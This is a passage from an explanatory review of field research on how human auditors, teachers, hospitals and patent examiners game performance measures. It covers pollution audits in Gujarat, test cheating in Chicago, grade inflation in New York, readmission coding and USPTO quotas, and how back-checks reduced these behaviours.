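- They had staff from engineering colleges back-check a random 20 per cent of the readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the rate but not which plants the checkers would visit.
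- In the second year, they paid auditors for accuracy. The half whose readings were closest to the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise back-checks at a sample of these plants. The researchers did not pass the results on to the regulator or use them to set anyone's pay.

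Back-checks at plants under the old system showed that auditors had under-reported pollution. The legal limit for particles in chimney gas was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported 93 per cent of plants as within the limit, and 73 per cent as just below it, between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The back-checks found only 19 per cent of plants in that band and 59 per cent above the limit.

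The back-checks did not show the same pile-up just under the limit. They would have if it had an innocent cause, such as plants spending just enough on filters to comply, or the government setting the limit at a level most plants could just meet. The back-checkers also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, and an auditor who aimed only to protect dirty clients would have had no reason to make clean ones look worse. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a figure just under the limit was cheaper than taking and documenting a sample. If so, many of these auditors never measured the pollution at all, much like the supervisor in Bac and Kucuksenel's model whom the agent pays not to search.

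The four changes together made the reports far more honest. Under the old system, across all the pollutants, auditors reported readings within the legal limit 29 percentage points more often than back-checkers did. The new rules reduced this gap by 23 points, or about 80 per cent. Some false reporting remained. For particles, auditors under the new rules reported 39 per cent of plants in the band just under the limit, while back-checkers found 14 per cent there.

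The new rules seem to have done more than attract better auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Within the same firm, readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new rules. A stricter comparison, which uses the gap between each firm's readings and the back-checks, points the same way but is imprecise enough that the difference could be due to chance.

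Plants could also avoid a bad report by submitting none. Each year, between a quarter and just over a third of plants submitted no report, under both the old and new rules. When the researchers gave extra weight to plants that resembled the missing ones, the effect on false compliance remained large.

#### What happened to the pollution

The audits were meant to reduce air and water pollution. About six months after the last audit visit, surveyors in a separate survey measured pollution at every plant they could reach. On average, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. (A standard deviation measures how widely a pollutant's readings vary.) The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions and were still over the limit afterwards.

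The regulator's penalties explain this fairly well. When its inspectors found pollution up to one and a half times the limit, it closed the plant, threatened to close it, or cut its power in fewer than 10 per cent of cases. When they found more than ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70 per cent. So only the worst polluters had much to fear from an honest audit. Under a regulator that ignored the reports, better audits might have had no effect on pollution.

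The size of the reduction is less certain than its direction. A few plants under the old system had extremely high readings, and capping the most extreme values shrinks the estimate from 0.21 to 0.14 or 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping, because these plants had a history of violations and also showed high pollution on other measurements. They estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced about $7,300 in benefits, but call those numbers far from definitive.

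#### Which of the four changes mattered

The experiment can't separate the effects of the individual changes, because every plant under the new rules got all of them. The researchers judged that there were too few plants to test each change separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business despite the back-checks. Random assignment would not help much if the fee were too low to pay for measurements, and a plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor if no one checked the work.

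Accuracy pay began a year after the other changes, which gives some evidence about its separate effect. When it began, at the start of the second year, reported pollution at the plants under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, while reports from the other plants showed no such jump. This is consistent with an effect of accuracy pay, but accuracy pay was not randomized separately from the other changes, so something else that affected the same plants at that time could have caused the jump. Reports were already more honest in the first year, when inaccurate auditors faced no stated penalty, though auditors may have guessed that they would lose future work.

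The evidence about the back-checks is weaker, and the researchers call it tentative. Near the end of the experiment, audit firms that had just had a back-check at a plant under the old rules began to report more accurately at other plants under those rules. The researchers think these firms had realised that their work under the old rules might now be checked too.

### Who cheats when checking falls

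*Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (2002), by Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, reports an experiment at a telephone call centre whose employees could claim successful calls they had not made. The centre secretly varied how often it checked these claims but did not change the pay. Economists often assume that employees are "rational cheaters", who shirk whenever the gain exceeds the expected cost. A significant fraction of the callers behaved this way and made more false claims when the centre checked less often.

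Many others did not take advantage. According to a summary by Innovation Growth Lab, those who did tended to think their employer unfair or uncaring. It puts the difference between the opportunistic employees and the rest at 78 per cent, measured by how their ratio of bad calls to good ones responded to the change in checking. The suppression model represents this kind of variation with m, the smallest amount of money for which a reviewer will lie. The call centre results suggest that m may depend on how the employer behaves. But the researchers varied the checking, not the employer's fairness, so people may have cheated because they felt aggrieved, or they may have come to feel aggrieved as a way to justify cheating.

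The call centre and the word game both had a large honest group. Even with $2 a round on offer and apparently no chance of discovery, about 70 per cent of the students never made a false claim. In Gujarat, auditors routinely reported that plants complied when they didn't. This could happen even if Indian auditors were as honest as American students, because plants could choose whichever auditor offered the mildest report at the lowest price, whereas each student and each caller decided alone. An honest firm that charged the full cost of measurement would lose clients to a firm that made its figures up, so a minority of dishonest firms could write most of the reports. The selection of dishonest firms wasn't complete, however, as Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more.

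### Tax collectors paid by revenue

A property tax collector is a reviewer whose assessment of a house's value determines how much tax the owner pays. In *Tax Farming Redux*, Khan, Khwaja and Olken (2014) tested performance pay for these officials in Punjab, Pakistan. They randomly assigned 482 tax units to one of three bonus schemes or to a comparison group without bonuses. According to IGC, a development research centre, one scheme rewarded staff for collecting more than the historical average, another also rewarded them for taxpayers' satisfaction and accurate assessments, and a third paid a fixed sum plus a performance bonus at the end of the year.

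Khan and colleagues found that, after two years, the units with bonuses collected about 10 per cent more revenue than the comparison group. Those rewarded for revenue alone collected the most, nearly 14 per cent more, and taxpayers in their areas were hardly less satisfied. This is evidence against the simplest version of the multitask argument, under which staff paid only for revenue should have neglected everything else. One possible reason is that valuing a house correctly serves both revenue and accuracy.

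The extra revenue came from a small number of properties whose taxes rose sharply when collectors began to tax them at their true value. Most property owners in the areas with bonuses did not pay more tax but reported higher bribes. Khan and colleagues attribute both findings to bargaining between collectors and taxpayers.

For example, suppose a house's owner should pay 10,000 rupees in tax but pays 4,000 because the official record undervalues the house. The owner saves 6,000 rupees as long as the collector leaves the record alone, which a collector with no bonus might do for a bribe of 1,000. If the collector instead gets 30 per cent of any extra revenue, correcting the record would earn a bonus of 1,800 rupees, so the collector will no longer accept a smaller bribe. The owner would still rather pay 1,800 to the collector than 6,000 to the government, so the house stays undervalued. If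 the two can't agree on a price, or the owner refuses to bargain, the collector corrects the record and the government gets its money.

Tirole's remedy for collusion was to pay the supervisor more than the bribe would. The bonuses in Punjab appear to have been large enough to do this for only a minority of properties. Where the bonus was too small, it still helped the collector, who had more to gain by refusing a bribe and so could hold out for a larger one. Tax receipts really did rise, so a government that looked only at receipts would have missed this. The researchers found the bribes because they also had reports from taxpayers.

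### Loan officers judging the same loans

A loan officer reviews applications and predicts which borrowers will repay. In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2013) compared three ways of paying for this judgement in a series of experiments with commercial bank loan officers in an emerging market. The first scheme paid officers for making loans, another paid modestly for loans that performed well, and the strongest rewarded good loans and penalised officers for defaults.

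Loan officers under the strongest scheme put more effort into screening, and their lending decisions were more profitable. This supports the case for paying reviewers to be right, at least where it eventually becomes clear who was right. But deferred rewards and limited liability, both common in bank pay, weakened the effect. Limited liability means an officer can lose only so much, however badly a loan turns out.

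Delay and limited liability matter for other reviewers too. Baker's argument favours measures that respond to the right kinds of effort, such as accidents over the following year, but a payer has to wait for such a measure, and the delay reduces its effect on behaviour. Limited liability also caps the penalty in the suppression model. An employer can't deter a reviewer with a $49,000 penalty if the reviewer has only $5,000 to lose.

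Officers under permissive incentives also rated the same loans as significantly less risky than officers under pay for performance did. Since the loans were the same, the difference must come from the officers' judgement. The officers were trained professionals, many with years of experience. Their response to money did not vary with how optimistic, overconfident or risk-averse they were, so a bank could not have avoided the problem by hiring more cautious people.

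An officer who gave a loan a low risk rating may have believed the rating, having had a reason to like the loan and found grounds to do so, or may have chosen it to fit a decision already made. Either way, the bank's risk figures are wrong. An experiment can detect this bias by assigning the same cases under different pay rules. The bias is much harder to see in a bank's own records, because officers choose whom to lend to.

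### Whether checking or pay does the work

A higher fee alone would probably not have made Gujarat's auditors honest. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an auditor who switched from inventing figures to measuring spent about 26,000 rupees more per plant on travel, sampling and laboratory work, but the average payment rose by only 21,000. On average, an auditor could therefore have made more by taking the larger fee and still inventing the figures, unless someone was likely to find out. They also cite research on hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires by the economists Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky, who found that higher wages reduced corruption only when an audit was reasonably likely. The fee still mattered, because an auditor who receives 24,000 rupees for a job that costs 40,000 can't do it properly, however often someone checks.

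Checking can also fail to improve work, or make other behaviour worse. In *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, researchers hired students to identify euro coins and checked the work of some of them. Checking improved the work only when it came with harsh penalties for mistakes, and it made the students less punctual whether the penalties were harsh or not. About 10 per cent of the students stole coins, whether or not their work was checked. A loss of goodwill seems a better explanation for the fall in punctuality than effort diversion, because arriving on time hardly competes with looking carefully at a coin. That would fit the call centre, where the callers who exploited weaker checks tended to be those who thought badly of their employer. Someone who inspects a sample of a reviewer's work and punishes every mismatch may get more accurate reports on the inspected items but less help with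 everything else.

Back-checks were also well suited to Gujarat because auditors there misreported routinely. If each visit has an independent 20 per cent chance of a back-check, an auditor who invents figures on ten visits has an 89 per cent chance that at least one of them will be checked. An auditor who protects one valued client on one visit has a 20 per cent chance of being checked, and can blame any mismatch on the plant's emissions, which do vary from day to day. The experiment is therefore good evidence that back-checks combined with independent payment can reduce routine false reporting, but much weaker evidence about a reviewer who reports honestly all year and hides a single serious finding.

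## Traces of gaming in school and hospital records

Few payers can assign pay rules at random or send a second team to repeat the measurements, as researchers did in Gujarat. Most have only the records, which the people being judged have often filled in themselves. Researchers then look for patterns that honest work would rarely produce, such as gains that vanish the next year, improbable strings of answers, or too many results just past a cut-off. They also compare the rewarded figure with one that carries no reward. All of these signs can have innocent causes, and much of the research consists of ruling those causes out.

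### Answer sheets in Chicago

Each spring, pupils in Chicago's public schools took a multiple-choice test of reading and mathematics. School staff then "cleaned" the answer sheets, rubbing out stray marks and darkening faint ones, which gave them a chance to change answers. *Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary classrooms each year. Jacob and Levitt used a database of every answer that pupils gave between 1993 and 2000, because they had no access to the sheets and couldn't look for erasures.

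Their first indicator was a large gain that didn't last. Pupils whose teacher corrects their answers haven't learned anything extra, so they should do badly the following year, when somebody else has their answer sheets. For each classroom, Jacob and Levitt calculated

score = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

where a rank of 0 is the smallest gain among comparable classrooms and 1 is the largest, and next year's gain is for the same pupils. A class with a gain at the 95th percentile this year and the 10th percentile next year scores 0.90 + 0.81 = 1.71. If the gain came from a talented teacher and the pupils were at the 60th percentile the next year, the score is 0.90 + 0.16 = 1.06.

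The second indicator was suspicious patterns of answers. The quickest way to cheat is to correct the answers to the same few consecutive questions on many answer sheets. The sheets then share a block of identical answers, often on questions that the pupils would usually get wrong. Jacob and Levitt estimated how likely each pupil was to give each answer, then searched each classroom's answers for the matching block least likely to have arisen by chance. They also looked for answers that matched unusually often across the whole test, for matching that was much stronger on some questions than others, and for pupils who got hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

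Neither indicator alone is strong evidence of cheating. A class that has a lucky year will probably do worse the next, and students whose teacher spends months on fractions may give similar answers to every question about fractions. But these innocent causes have little reason to occur together, and in most classrooms the two indicators were only weakly related. Among the classrooms with the most suspicious answers, however, the share with a large gain that vanished the next year rose sharply.

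Suppose 1,000 classrooms take a test, and 50 of them are in the top 5 per cent for suspicious answers. If suspicious answers were unrelated to score gains that later vanish, only two or three of those 50 would also be in the top 5 per cent for such gains. If 14 are, about 11 of them need another explanation. Jacob and Levitt estimated the excess in this way, after allowing for the slight relationship between the two indicators in ordinary classrooms. The excess was between 1.1 and 2.1 per cent of classrooms on any one test, and between 3.4 and 5.6 per cent on at least one of the year's four tests, depending on the cut-offs they chose. This method gives a rough count of the classrooms that cheated but doesn't identify which ones did.

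The estimate is probably too low. When Jacob and Levitt altered real answers to imitate cheating, their method caught only 4 per cent of cases in which a teacher had corrected three consecutive answers for a quarter of the class. With six corrected answers for half the class, it still caught fewer than 60 per cent. It wrongly flagged only 2 per cent of simulated classes in which half the pupils had honestly improved by six questions. The method also misses gaming that leaves normal-looking answers. They cite research which found that schools fed pupils more calories on test days and were especially likely to suspend disruptive pupils during testing periods.

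In spring 2002, the school system let the researchers check their predictions by retesting more than 100 classrooms a few weeks after the original test, under conditions that prevented teachers from cheating. The table gives the average gains in reading since the previous year, in the test's standard score units.

| Classrooms | Gain on the original test | Gain on the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Large gain and suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 |
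| Suspicious answers but no large gain | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gain but ordinary answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and mathematics combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

In the classrooms the researchers thought most likely to have cheated, the gain fell to slightly below the citywide average of 14.3. The classrooms with large gains and ordinary answers kept their gains. In the second row, the teachers seem to have cheated to make poor results look normal. A payer who investigated only unusually large improvements would have missed this. The retest was a back-check, and the school system disciplined some teachers, principals and other staff based on its results.

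Cheating also rose with pressure. From 1996 the city put schools on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of their pupils reached national norms in reading, and it could close a school on probation and dismiss or reassign all its staff. It also stopped promoting pupils in certain grades who scored below a minimum. In classrooms one standard deviation below average, the likelihood of cheating on a given test rose by 0.43 percentage points under the probation policy and by about 0.65 points under the promotion policy, from a base rate of 1.1 per cent. Classrooms equally far above average, where the policies posed little threat, showed no significant change. The city didn't dismiss the staff of any elementary school on probation during those years, so the threat alone seems to have been enough to increase cheating.

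Teachers also cheated more when it was easier. Those who gave the test to their own pupils were about 50 per cent more likely to cheat. Cheating was 65 per cent less likely in classes that combined two grades, where a teacher would have needed two sets of correct answers.

### Pass marks in New York

Until 2012, teachers in New York marked the exams that decided whether students at their own school could graduate. These exams, the Regents Examinations, include essays and other open questions, and students needed 65 out of 100 in each of five core subjects for a standard diploma. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Education, students were five times as likely to score 65 as 64 on the English exam, and 14 times as likely in history.

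Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, used this threshold effect to estimate how many scores teachers had inflated. They took 1.6 million core exams from New York City between 2004 and 2010 and drew a smooth curve through the scores well away from the pass marks. The curve predicts how many students would have received each score near a pass mark if teachers had ignored it. If it predicts 1,000 scores just below 65, but there are only 560, and there are about 440 more than predicted at 65 or slightly above, then teachers probably raised about 440 of the 1,000. In the actual data, Dee and colleagues estimated that teachers inflated about 44 per cent of the scores within reach of a pass mark, or about 6 per cent of all the exams.

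Some of the unevenness came from the marking scheme. In English, one more point on an essay typically raised the final score by four, so a generous grader could turn a 63 into a 67 but not a 65. The researchers therefore counted extra scores just above the pass mark as well as exactly on it.

Honest re-marking is a more plausible innocent explanation, but it doesn't fit the scores well. The state required schools to mark maths and science exams a second time if they scored between 60 and 64. Genuine corrections would have lowered some scores and pushed others well past the pass mark, but almost all the extra scores in these subjects were exactly 55 or 65. The city's younger pupils also took tests with important cut-offs. The state marked those tests centrally, and the scores showed no such pile-up.

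The pile-up changed with the rules, as the theory predicts. It shrank at 55 as that score stopped counting towards graduation. In 2011, after newspapers reported the pattern, the state banned schools from re-marking an exam because of its final score. In 2012, some of the city's schools began sending their exams to central locations, where teachers from other schools marked them.

| Share of near-miss scores inflated (65 pass mark) | Schools that moved to central marking in 2012 | Other schools |
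|---|---|---|
| June 2010, old rules | 73% | 62% |
| June 2011, second marking banned | 17% | 13% |
| June 2012, central marking in the first group only | under 1% | 12% |

By June 2013 every school in the city used central marking, and the inflation had disappeared. Central marking came after the ban and the bad publicity, so it might not have been enough on its own to end the inflation.

#### Graders with no bonus at stake

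Teachers received no bonus for raising an individual score, and pressure on their schools doesn't explain the inflation either. Teachers inflated 60 per cent of near-miss scores before the city and federal governments began holding schools accountable for results, and 42 per cent afterwards. Inflation was about equally common in schools with good and bad official ratings. Between 2007 and 2010, a randomised experiment offered some schools up to $3,000 per union-represented staff member if they met targets that included Regents pass rates. Teachers inflated 41 per cent of near-miss scores in those schools and 44 per cent in the comparison schools.

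Dee and colleagues think that teachers mostly wanted to spare students the consequences of narrowly failing. The amount of inflation varied between subjects within a school and persisted most where the same teachers stayed, so it seems to have depended partly on who was marking. The data didn't identify individual graders, so this account of their motives is a well-supported guess. Still, the results show that a threshold effect can be strong evidence that reviewers changed their verdicts without showing that they did it for money. An employer who abolished a bonus in response to such a pattern might see no improvement.

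Inflating scores out of kindness also had mixed effects on students. A student whose score a teacher inflated was about 17 percentage points more likely to graduate, but about 10 points less likely to meet the requirements for a more advanced diploma. Once the inflation stopped, most students who narrowly failed retook the exam, and some did much better. Inflated scores had let earlier students pass without learning the material properly.

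### Waiting times in England

From the early 2000s, hospital emergency departments in England had to deal with patients within four hours. In the official figures, the share of patients who spent longer than that in the department fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent by the spring of 2004. In 2004/05 the official share seen within four hours reached 96 per cent, but Bevan and Hood note that only 77 per cent of patients in an independent survey said they had been seen that fast.

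Patients had no stake in the hospital's rating, so their answers are a useful second measure. But the gap of 19 points is not an estimate of false reporting, because patients may misremember how long they waited, or count from when they walk through the door instead of when a clerk registers them. The survey also suggests that some of the improvement was real, because two years earlier only 69 per cent of patients had reported a wait of under four hours.

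Bevan and Hood describe several ways hospitals improved their figures. Some brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring their performance. Others left patients in ambulances outside until the emergency department was confident of seeing them within four hours, which could delay those ambulances' response to other emergencies. Waiting times also clustered at the four-hour mark, although much less sharply than ambulance response times did at eight minutes.

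Researchers who looked for such effects across the whole system reached more favourable conclusions. Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, studied the four-hour target and found large improvements in waiting times and no evidence of the harmful side effects they tested for. Propper and colleagues (2010), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, studied the targets for planned hospital treatment by comparing England with Scotland, which had a different policy. They concluded that the targets had shortened waits without drawing effort away from less closely monitored care or leaving patients in worse health when they went home.

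These findings are compatible with the gaming that Bevan and Hood describe. If 10 hospitals out of 150 leave patients in ambulances while the rest hire more nurses, inspectors will find real abuses that may hardly show in the national average. Researchers can also detect only the side effects they have data on. A count of emergency waits, for example, would not have included the English eye patients who lost their sight.

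Gruber, Hoe and Stoye show in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* that a threshold effect can accompany better care. They used the cluster of waiting times around four hours to work out which patients the target had affected. Doctors had changed their decisions to meet the target, and admitted more patients to hospital. Yet deaths fell among the affected patients, and the evidence pointed to shorter waits as the likely reason. Hurrying to meet the target still meant seeing patients sooner, whereas raising a New York student's score from 64 to 65 taught the student nothing. Some of the extra hospital admissions, however, may have had no medical purpose.

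### Patients whom doctors leave out

General practitioners have an obvious way to game the British scheme that pays them for the quality of their care. Practices earn more when a larger share of their patients meet certain targets, but doctors may exclude patients from the calculation if a target is unsuitable for them. Suppose 80 of a practice's 100 patients with high blood pressure meet the blood pressure target. If the doctor excludes 10 of the other 20, the practice's result rises from 80 to 89 per cent without any change in patients' blood pressure.

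The exclusions also have a good purpose. Without them, a doctor might lose money by respecting a frail patient's refusal of treatment, or give the patient drugs that do more harm than good. *Exclusion of Patients from Pay-for-Performance Targets by English Physicians* (Doran et al., 2008) found generally low exclusion rates and little evidence of widespread gaming.

The exclusion rate alone can't show whether a particular exclusion was justified, because a practice with many frail patients should exclude more. But each exclusion leaves a record that an outside doctor can check against the patient's notes. Payers can't check Campbell's unrecorded burglaries as easily.

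### Readmissions in the United States

Medicare, the American public health insurance programme mainly for older people, penalises hospitals if too many of their patients return soon after going home. Many patients may return because the hospital gives poor care or only because they are very sick, so Medicare adjusts the figures for the illnesses that hospitals record.

This adjustment lets a hospital improve its result by changing its paperwork. Suppose 100 of its patients return, and the formula predicts 100 returns based on patients' recorded illnesses. If staff start listing diabetes and kidney disease that they previously left out, the formula might predict 110. The same 100 returns would then be 9 per cent below the prediction. The University of Michigan's *Hospital readmission reduction* reports that university researchers led by the surgeon Andrew Ibrahim attributed 63 per cent of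 the reported fall in readmissions to changes in how hospitals coded diagnoses.

Better coding is not necessarily gaming, because Medicare itself changed the rules for recording illness. *The Medical Hospital Readmission Reduction Program* (2019), a commentary in a medical journal, explains that Medicare began letting hospitals list up to 24 additional conditions for each patient, instead of 8, shortly after the programme became law. Patients would have looked sicker on paper even if every hospital had been honest. The new records may also have been more accurate than the old ones, in which case the reported improvement was still partly an illusion, but an unintended one.

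Changes in coding can't explain all of the fall in readmissions. MedPAC (2018), the body that advises the US Congress on Medicare, found that readmissions fell faster for the conditions covered by the programme than for other conditions, even before adjusting for recorded illness. But hospitals could also lower the unadjusted figures without improving care. MedPAC describes a concern that some returning patients were being treated in emergency departments or kept under "observation", a status that lets a hospital keep patients without formally admitting them.

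Gupta (2021), in *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals*, tried to separate better care from other responses by comparing hospitals that faced stronger and weaker penalties. Gupta estimated that hospitals' responses to the penalty caused two-thirds of the fall in readmissions, and that deaths from heart attacks also fell. Improved quality accounted for about half of the effect. An earlier version of the paper identifies the other mechanism as a change in whom hospitals chose to admit.

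Gupta's half and the Michigan researchers' 63 per cent measure different things. The Michigan figure is the share of the reported, risk-adjusted fall that came from coding, whatever the reason for the new codes. Gupta asked what hospitals did because of the penalty. A change in admissions is also harder to judge than a change in coding. The readmission rate falls when a hospital sends home a patient who doesn't need a bed, which is good medicine, but it also falls when the patient does need one, which is dangerous.

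Death rates could help to distinguish between these cases, though the evidence is mixed. Gupta's finding on heart attacks is encouraging, but among Medicare patients treated for heart failure or pneumonia, deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital rose after the programme began. It is still uncertain whether the programme caused the rise.

### When a target works despite gaming

*The Promise of Performance Pay?*, a review by Hasnain, Manning and Pierskalla that began as a World Bank working paper, found generally positive results for performance pay in public services. The stronger studies showed that bonuses tied to explicit standards can improve services, sometimes dramatically. Most of these studies were about teaching, health care and tax collection. The review also found little evidence that, at least in the short term, bonuses destroy people's own motivation to do good work. Hasnain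 and colleagues still warn policymakers to watch for gaming.

Gaming and real improvement can both contribute to a rise in the same figure. If a clinic's vaccination rate rises from 60 to 80 per cent after its nurses are offered a bonus, they may have vaccinated another 15 per cent of the children and invented records for another 5 per cent. The bonus would then have protected more children and also led to fraud. Whether it was worthwhile depends on how much the extra vaccinations were worth, what they cost, and what the nurses stopped doing to carry them out.

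The balance is likely to be better where the rewarded figure is close to what people want. Patients want shorter waits, so even a hospital that cares only about its rating will usually help them by seeing them sooner. The balance is likely to be worse where changing the record is much easier than improving the performance it measures. A New York grader could add a mark to an essay in seconds, whereas teaching the student enough to earn it might have taken weeks.

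Hasnain and colleagues group auditing with teaching and health care, as work that is hard for outsiders to observe but has measurable results. This overstates how measurable an audit's results are unless someone back-checks the reports, as happened in Gujarat. Vaccinated children and patients who survive a heart attack leave traces outside the record that earns the bonus, but an audit report often doesn't. Encouraging results from clinics are therefore weaker evidence about auditors than the shared category implies.

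The good results may not last either. Hasnain and colleagues found that few studies follow the effects of performance pay over time. In a scheme's first year, managers may find real improvements that are easy to make, and staff may not yet know where the checks are weak. Later, the easy improvements run out and people have had time to learn the rules. A study that ends after a year or two could easily miss the gradual spread of gaming that Bevan and Hood feared.

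## Records of patent examiners, loan officers and contract auditors

Other people can later check some reviewers' judgements. A second patent office may examine the same invention, a borrower repays or defaults, and a hospital can appeal against an auditor's finding. Researchers have used these checks to study reviewers whose employers pay them by volume, judge them by how their cases turn out, or give them a share of what they find. By contrast, US law forbids managers at the Internal Revenue Service to use enforcement results to evaluate staff.

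### Patent examiners and the count system

A patent examiner decides whether an invention is new, not obvious and clearly described. Much of the work is searching the "prior art", meaning earlier patents and technical literature. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) had 8,944 examiners in 2024 and measures their output in "counts". Each application is worth two counts, according to USPTO's public briefing *The Role of a Patent Examiner in the IP Community* (2025). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for the US Congress, reports in *Patent Office Should Strengthen Its Efforts to Address Persistent Examination and Quality* (2025) that an examiner earns 1.25 counts for the first decision and up to 0.5 for a later one.

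The number of counts an examiner must earn depends on the technology, the hours worked and the examiner's grade. A mid-grade examiner might get 16.6 hours for an application about fishing lures and 27.7 hours for one about satellite communication. The office multiplies the output it expects by 0.55 for the most junior grade and by 1.35 for senior ones. So the most junior examiner has 16.6/0.55 = 30.2 hours for the fishing lure application, and a senior one 16.6/1.35 = 12.3 hours.

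Promotion therefore leaves an examiner with less time for the same work, usually 10 to 15 per cent less at each step. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman followed individual examiners through a series of promotions. After a promotion, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and the extra patents were of below-average quality. Following the same people matters because a comparison of junior and senior staff might only show that the office promotes lenient examiners. But promotion also brings lighter supervision, so the reduced time may not be the only cause.

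IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) reports that, in data on 1.4 million applications, examiners at grade 14 had a grant rate 29 per cent higher than those at grade 7. Frakes and Wasserman estimated that doubling examination time would cut the office's overall grant rate by 19 percentage points. Grade 7 examiners already get nearly twice as long as grade 14 examiners, so the estimate is not far outside the range of what the office has tried.

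Even honest examiners can come to favor granting patents. To reject an application as unoriginal, an examiner has to find the earlier invention and explain the resemblance, but an examiner who runs out of time and has found nothing can grant the patent. Rejected applicants can also pay to continue the examination as often as they like. GAO's *Patent Office Should Define Quality, Reassess Incentives, and Improve Clarity* (2016) points out that, unless the applicant gives up, the office can close the case only by granting the patent.

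For that audit, GAO surveyed a random sample of 3,336 examiners, and 80 per cent of them replied. It estimated that 70 per cent of all examiners had less time than they needed for a thorough examination, and that more than 70 per cent had recently worked voluntary or unpaid overtime to meet their minimum targets. Nearly 70 per cent felt some pressure to avoid time-consuming decisions, though only 17 per cent felt a lot. Between 2009 and 2013, examiners earned bonuses averaging over $6,000 a year for output and timeliness, and the office offered none for quality.

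People with a quota have a reason to say it is too high, so the survey is weaker evidence than the grant rates. But GAO also cites a study by USPTO economists, which found that patents approved by senior examiners had 26 per cent higher odds of appearing in an infringement lawsuit than similar patents examined by junior staff. USPTO officials thought this was probably because junior examiners receive more time and supervision.

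#### The rush before the deadline

Patent examiners must meet quotas every two weeks. Frakes and Wasserman (2016) found in *Procrastination in the Workplace* that examiners completed nearly half of their first reports immediately before a deadline, and that this clustering increased sharply when they began working from home. The rushed reports often needed revision in later rounds, so the main harm was delay. Frakes and Wasserman attribute nearly a sixth of the annual growth in the patent office's backlog to procrastination.

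In 2011 the patent office added an incentive based on examiners' average review time, so that they were also rewarded for finishing early in the fortnight. NBER's *Deadline Effects on Productivity* (2024) summarises a later paper by the same two researchers, who studied the effects using more than 7 million applications. The share of reviews completed on the last day fell by about half. Before the reform, examiners had also issued more easily reversed first-round rejections as the deadline approached, and this spike almost vanished.

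These examiners rejected applications in a hurry, while the promoted examiners granted more. The two results are consistent if a hasty first rejection lets an examiner meet the current fortnight's quota and postpone the hard thinking until the next round. An examiner with too few hours for the whole application can't postpone the work.

The USPTO reduced both the delay and the pointless rejections by changing the measure, and Frakes and Wasserman found no sign that final decisions got worse. They took inventions for which applicants had sought patents from both the USPTO and the European Patent Office, which applies similar standards, and checked how often the two offices agreed. The reform did not change the rate of agreement.

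#### How the office checks quality

The USPTO does measure quality, and since 2021 quality has had the same weight as output in an examiner's rating. But until recently a senior examiner could make a clear error in every decision that a supervisor reviewed and still pass. The office calculated

error rate = reviews that found a clear error / all decisions the examiner issued

Supervisors had to review at least eight of an examiner's decisions a year, and an average examiner issued about 140. The error rate was the number of decisions found to have errors divided by all decisions issued. An examiner with errors in all eight reviewed decisions therefore had a rate of 8/140, or 5.7 per cent, which was within the 6.49 per cent limit for a "fully successful" rating. In effect, the formula counted every unreviewed decision as free of errors. It also rewarded volume a second time, because an examiner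 who rushed through 200 decisions could have errors in all twelve reviewed decisions and still pass, at 6 per cent.

The reviews were also weak because supervisors could choose which decisions to look at. One examiner told GAO that the supervisor let examiners pick the decisions themselves, so this examiner took care over the ones to be reviewed. Supervisors could also treat an error as a chance for coaching and leave it out of the calculation, which is a humane way to train people but makes the figures look better. In 2014, a former official told Congress of a saying that "a patent examiner never got fired for doing bad quality work", as long as the examiner did enough of it. In 2023, about 84 per cent of examiners received one of the top two ratings for quality, which the government reserves for unusually good work.

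The USPTO's nearest equivalent to a system of back-checks is a separate office that re-examines about 12,000 random decisions a year. GAO found 41 cases since October 2020 in which the office's managers had changed a completed review for reasons other than a technical mistake. In 39 of them, they changed the verdict from non-compliant to compliant. The managers have a motive to do this, since their bonuses depend partly on the compliance figures, but 41 changes in more than three years of reviews hardly affect those figures. Officials explained that they have a policy of not raising new objections once the examiner's department has seen a review. The more serious consequence of this policy is that errors the checkers miss at first are unlikely to be recorded later.

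#### The new appraisal plan

In October 2025 the USPTO changed how it rates examiners. The table, based on its briefing, shows the main differences.

| | Year to September 2025 | From October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of output in the rating | 30% | 40% |
| Weight of quality | 30% | 40% |
| Weight of meeting deadlines | 30% | 10% |
| Share of output target needed to be "fully successful" | 95% | 100% |
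| Output expected of the highest grade, relative to grade 12 | 1.35 | 1.45 |
| In-depth reviews of each examiner per quarter | at least 2 | at least 4 |

Supervisors now also make a shorter check of senior examiners' first decisions before sending them to applicants. This should make careless work riskier, but the higher targets leave less time for careful work. *As USPTO raises production goals, examiners' quality concerns grow* (Robertson, 2025) reports that some examiners expect quality to slip. If the office keeps its old formula and limit, the extra reviews will also achieve less than they could, because an examiner with 140 decisions and 16 reviews could fail nine of the reviews and still pass.

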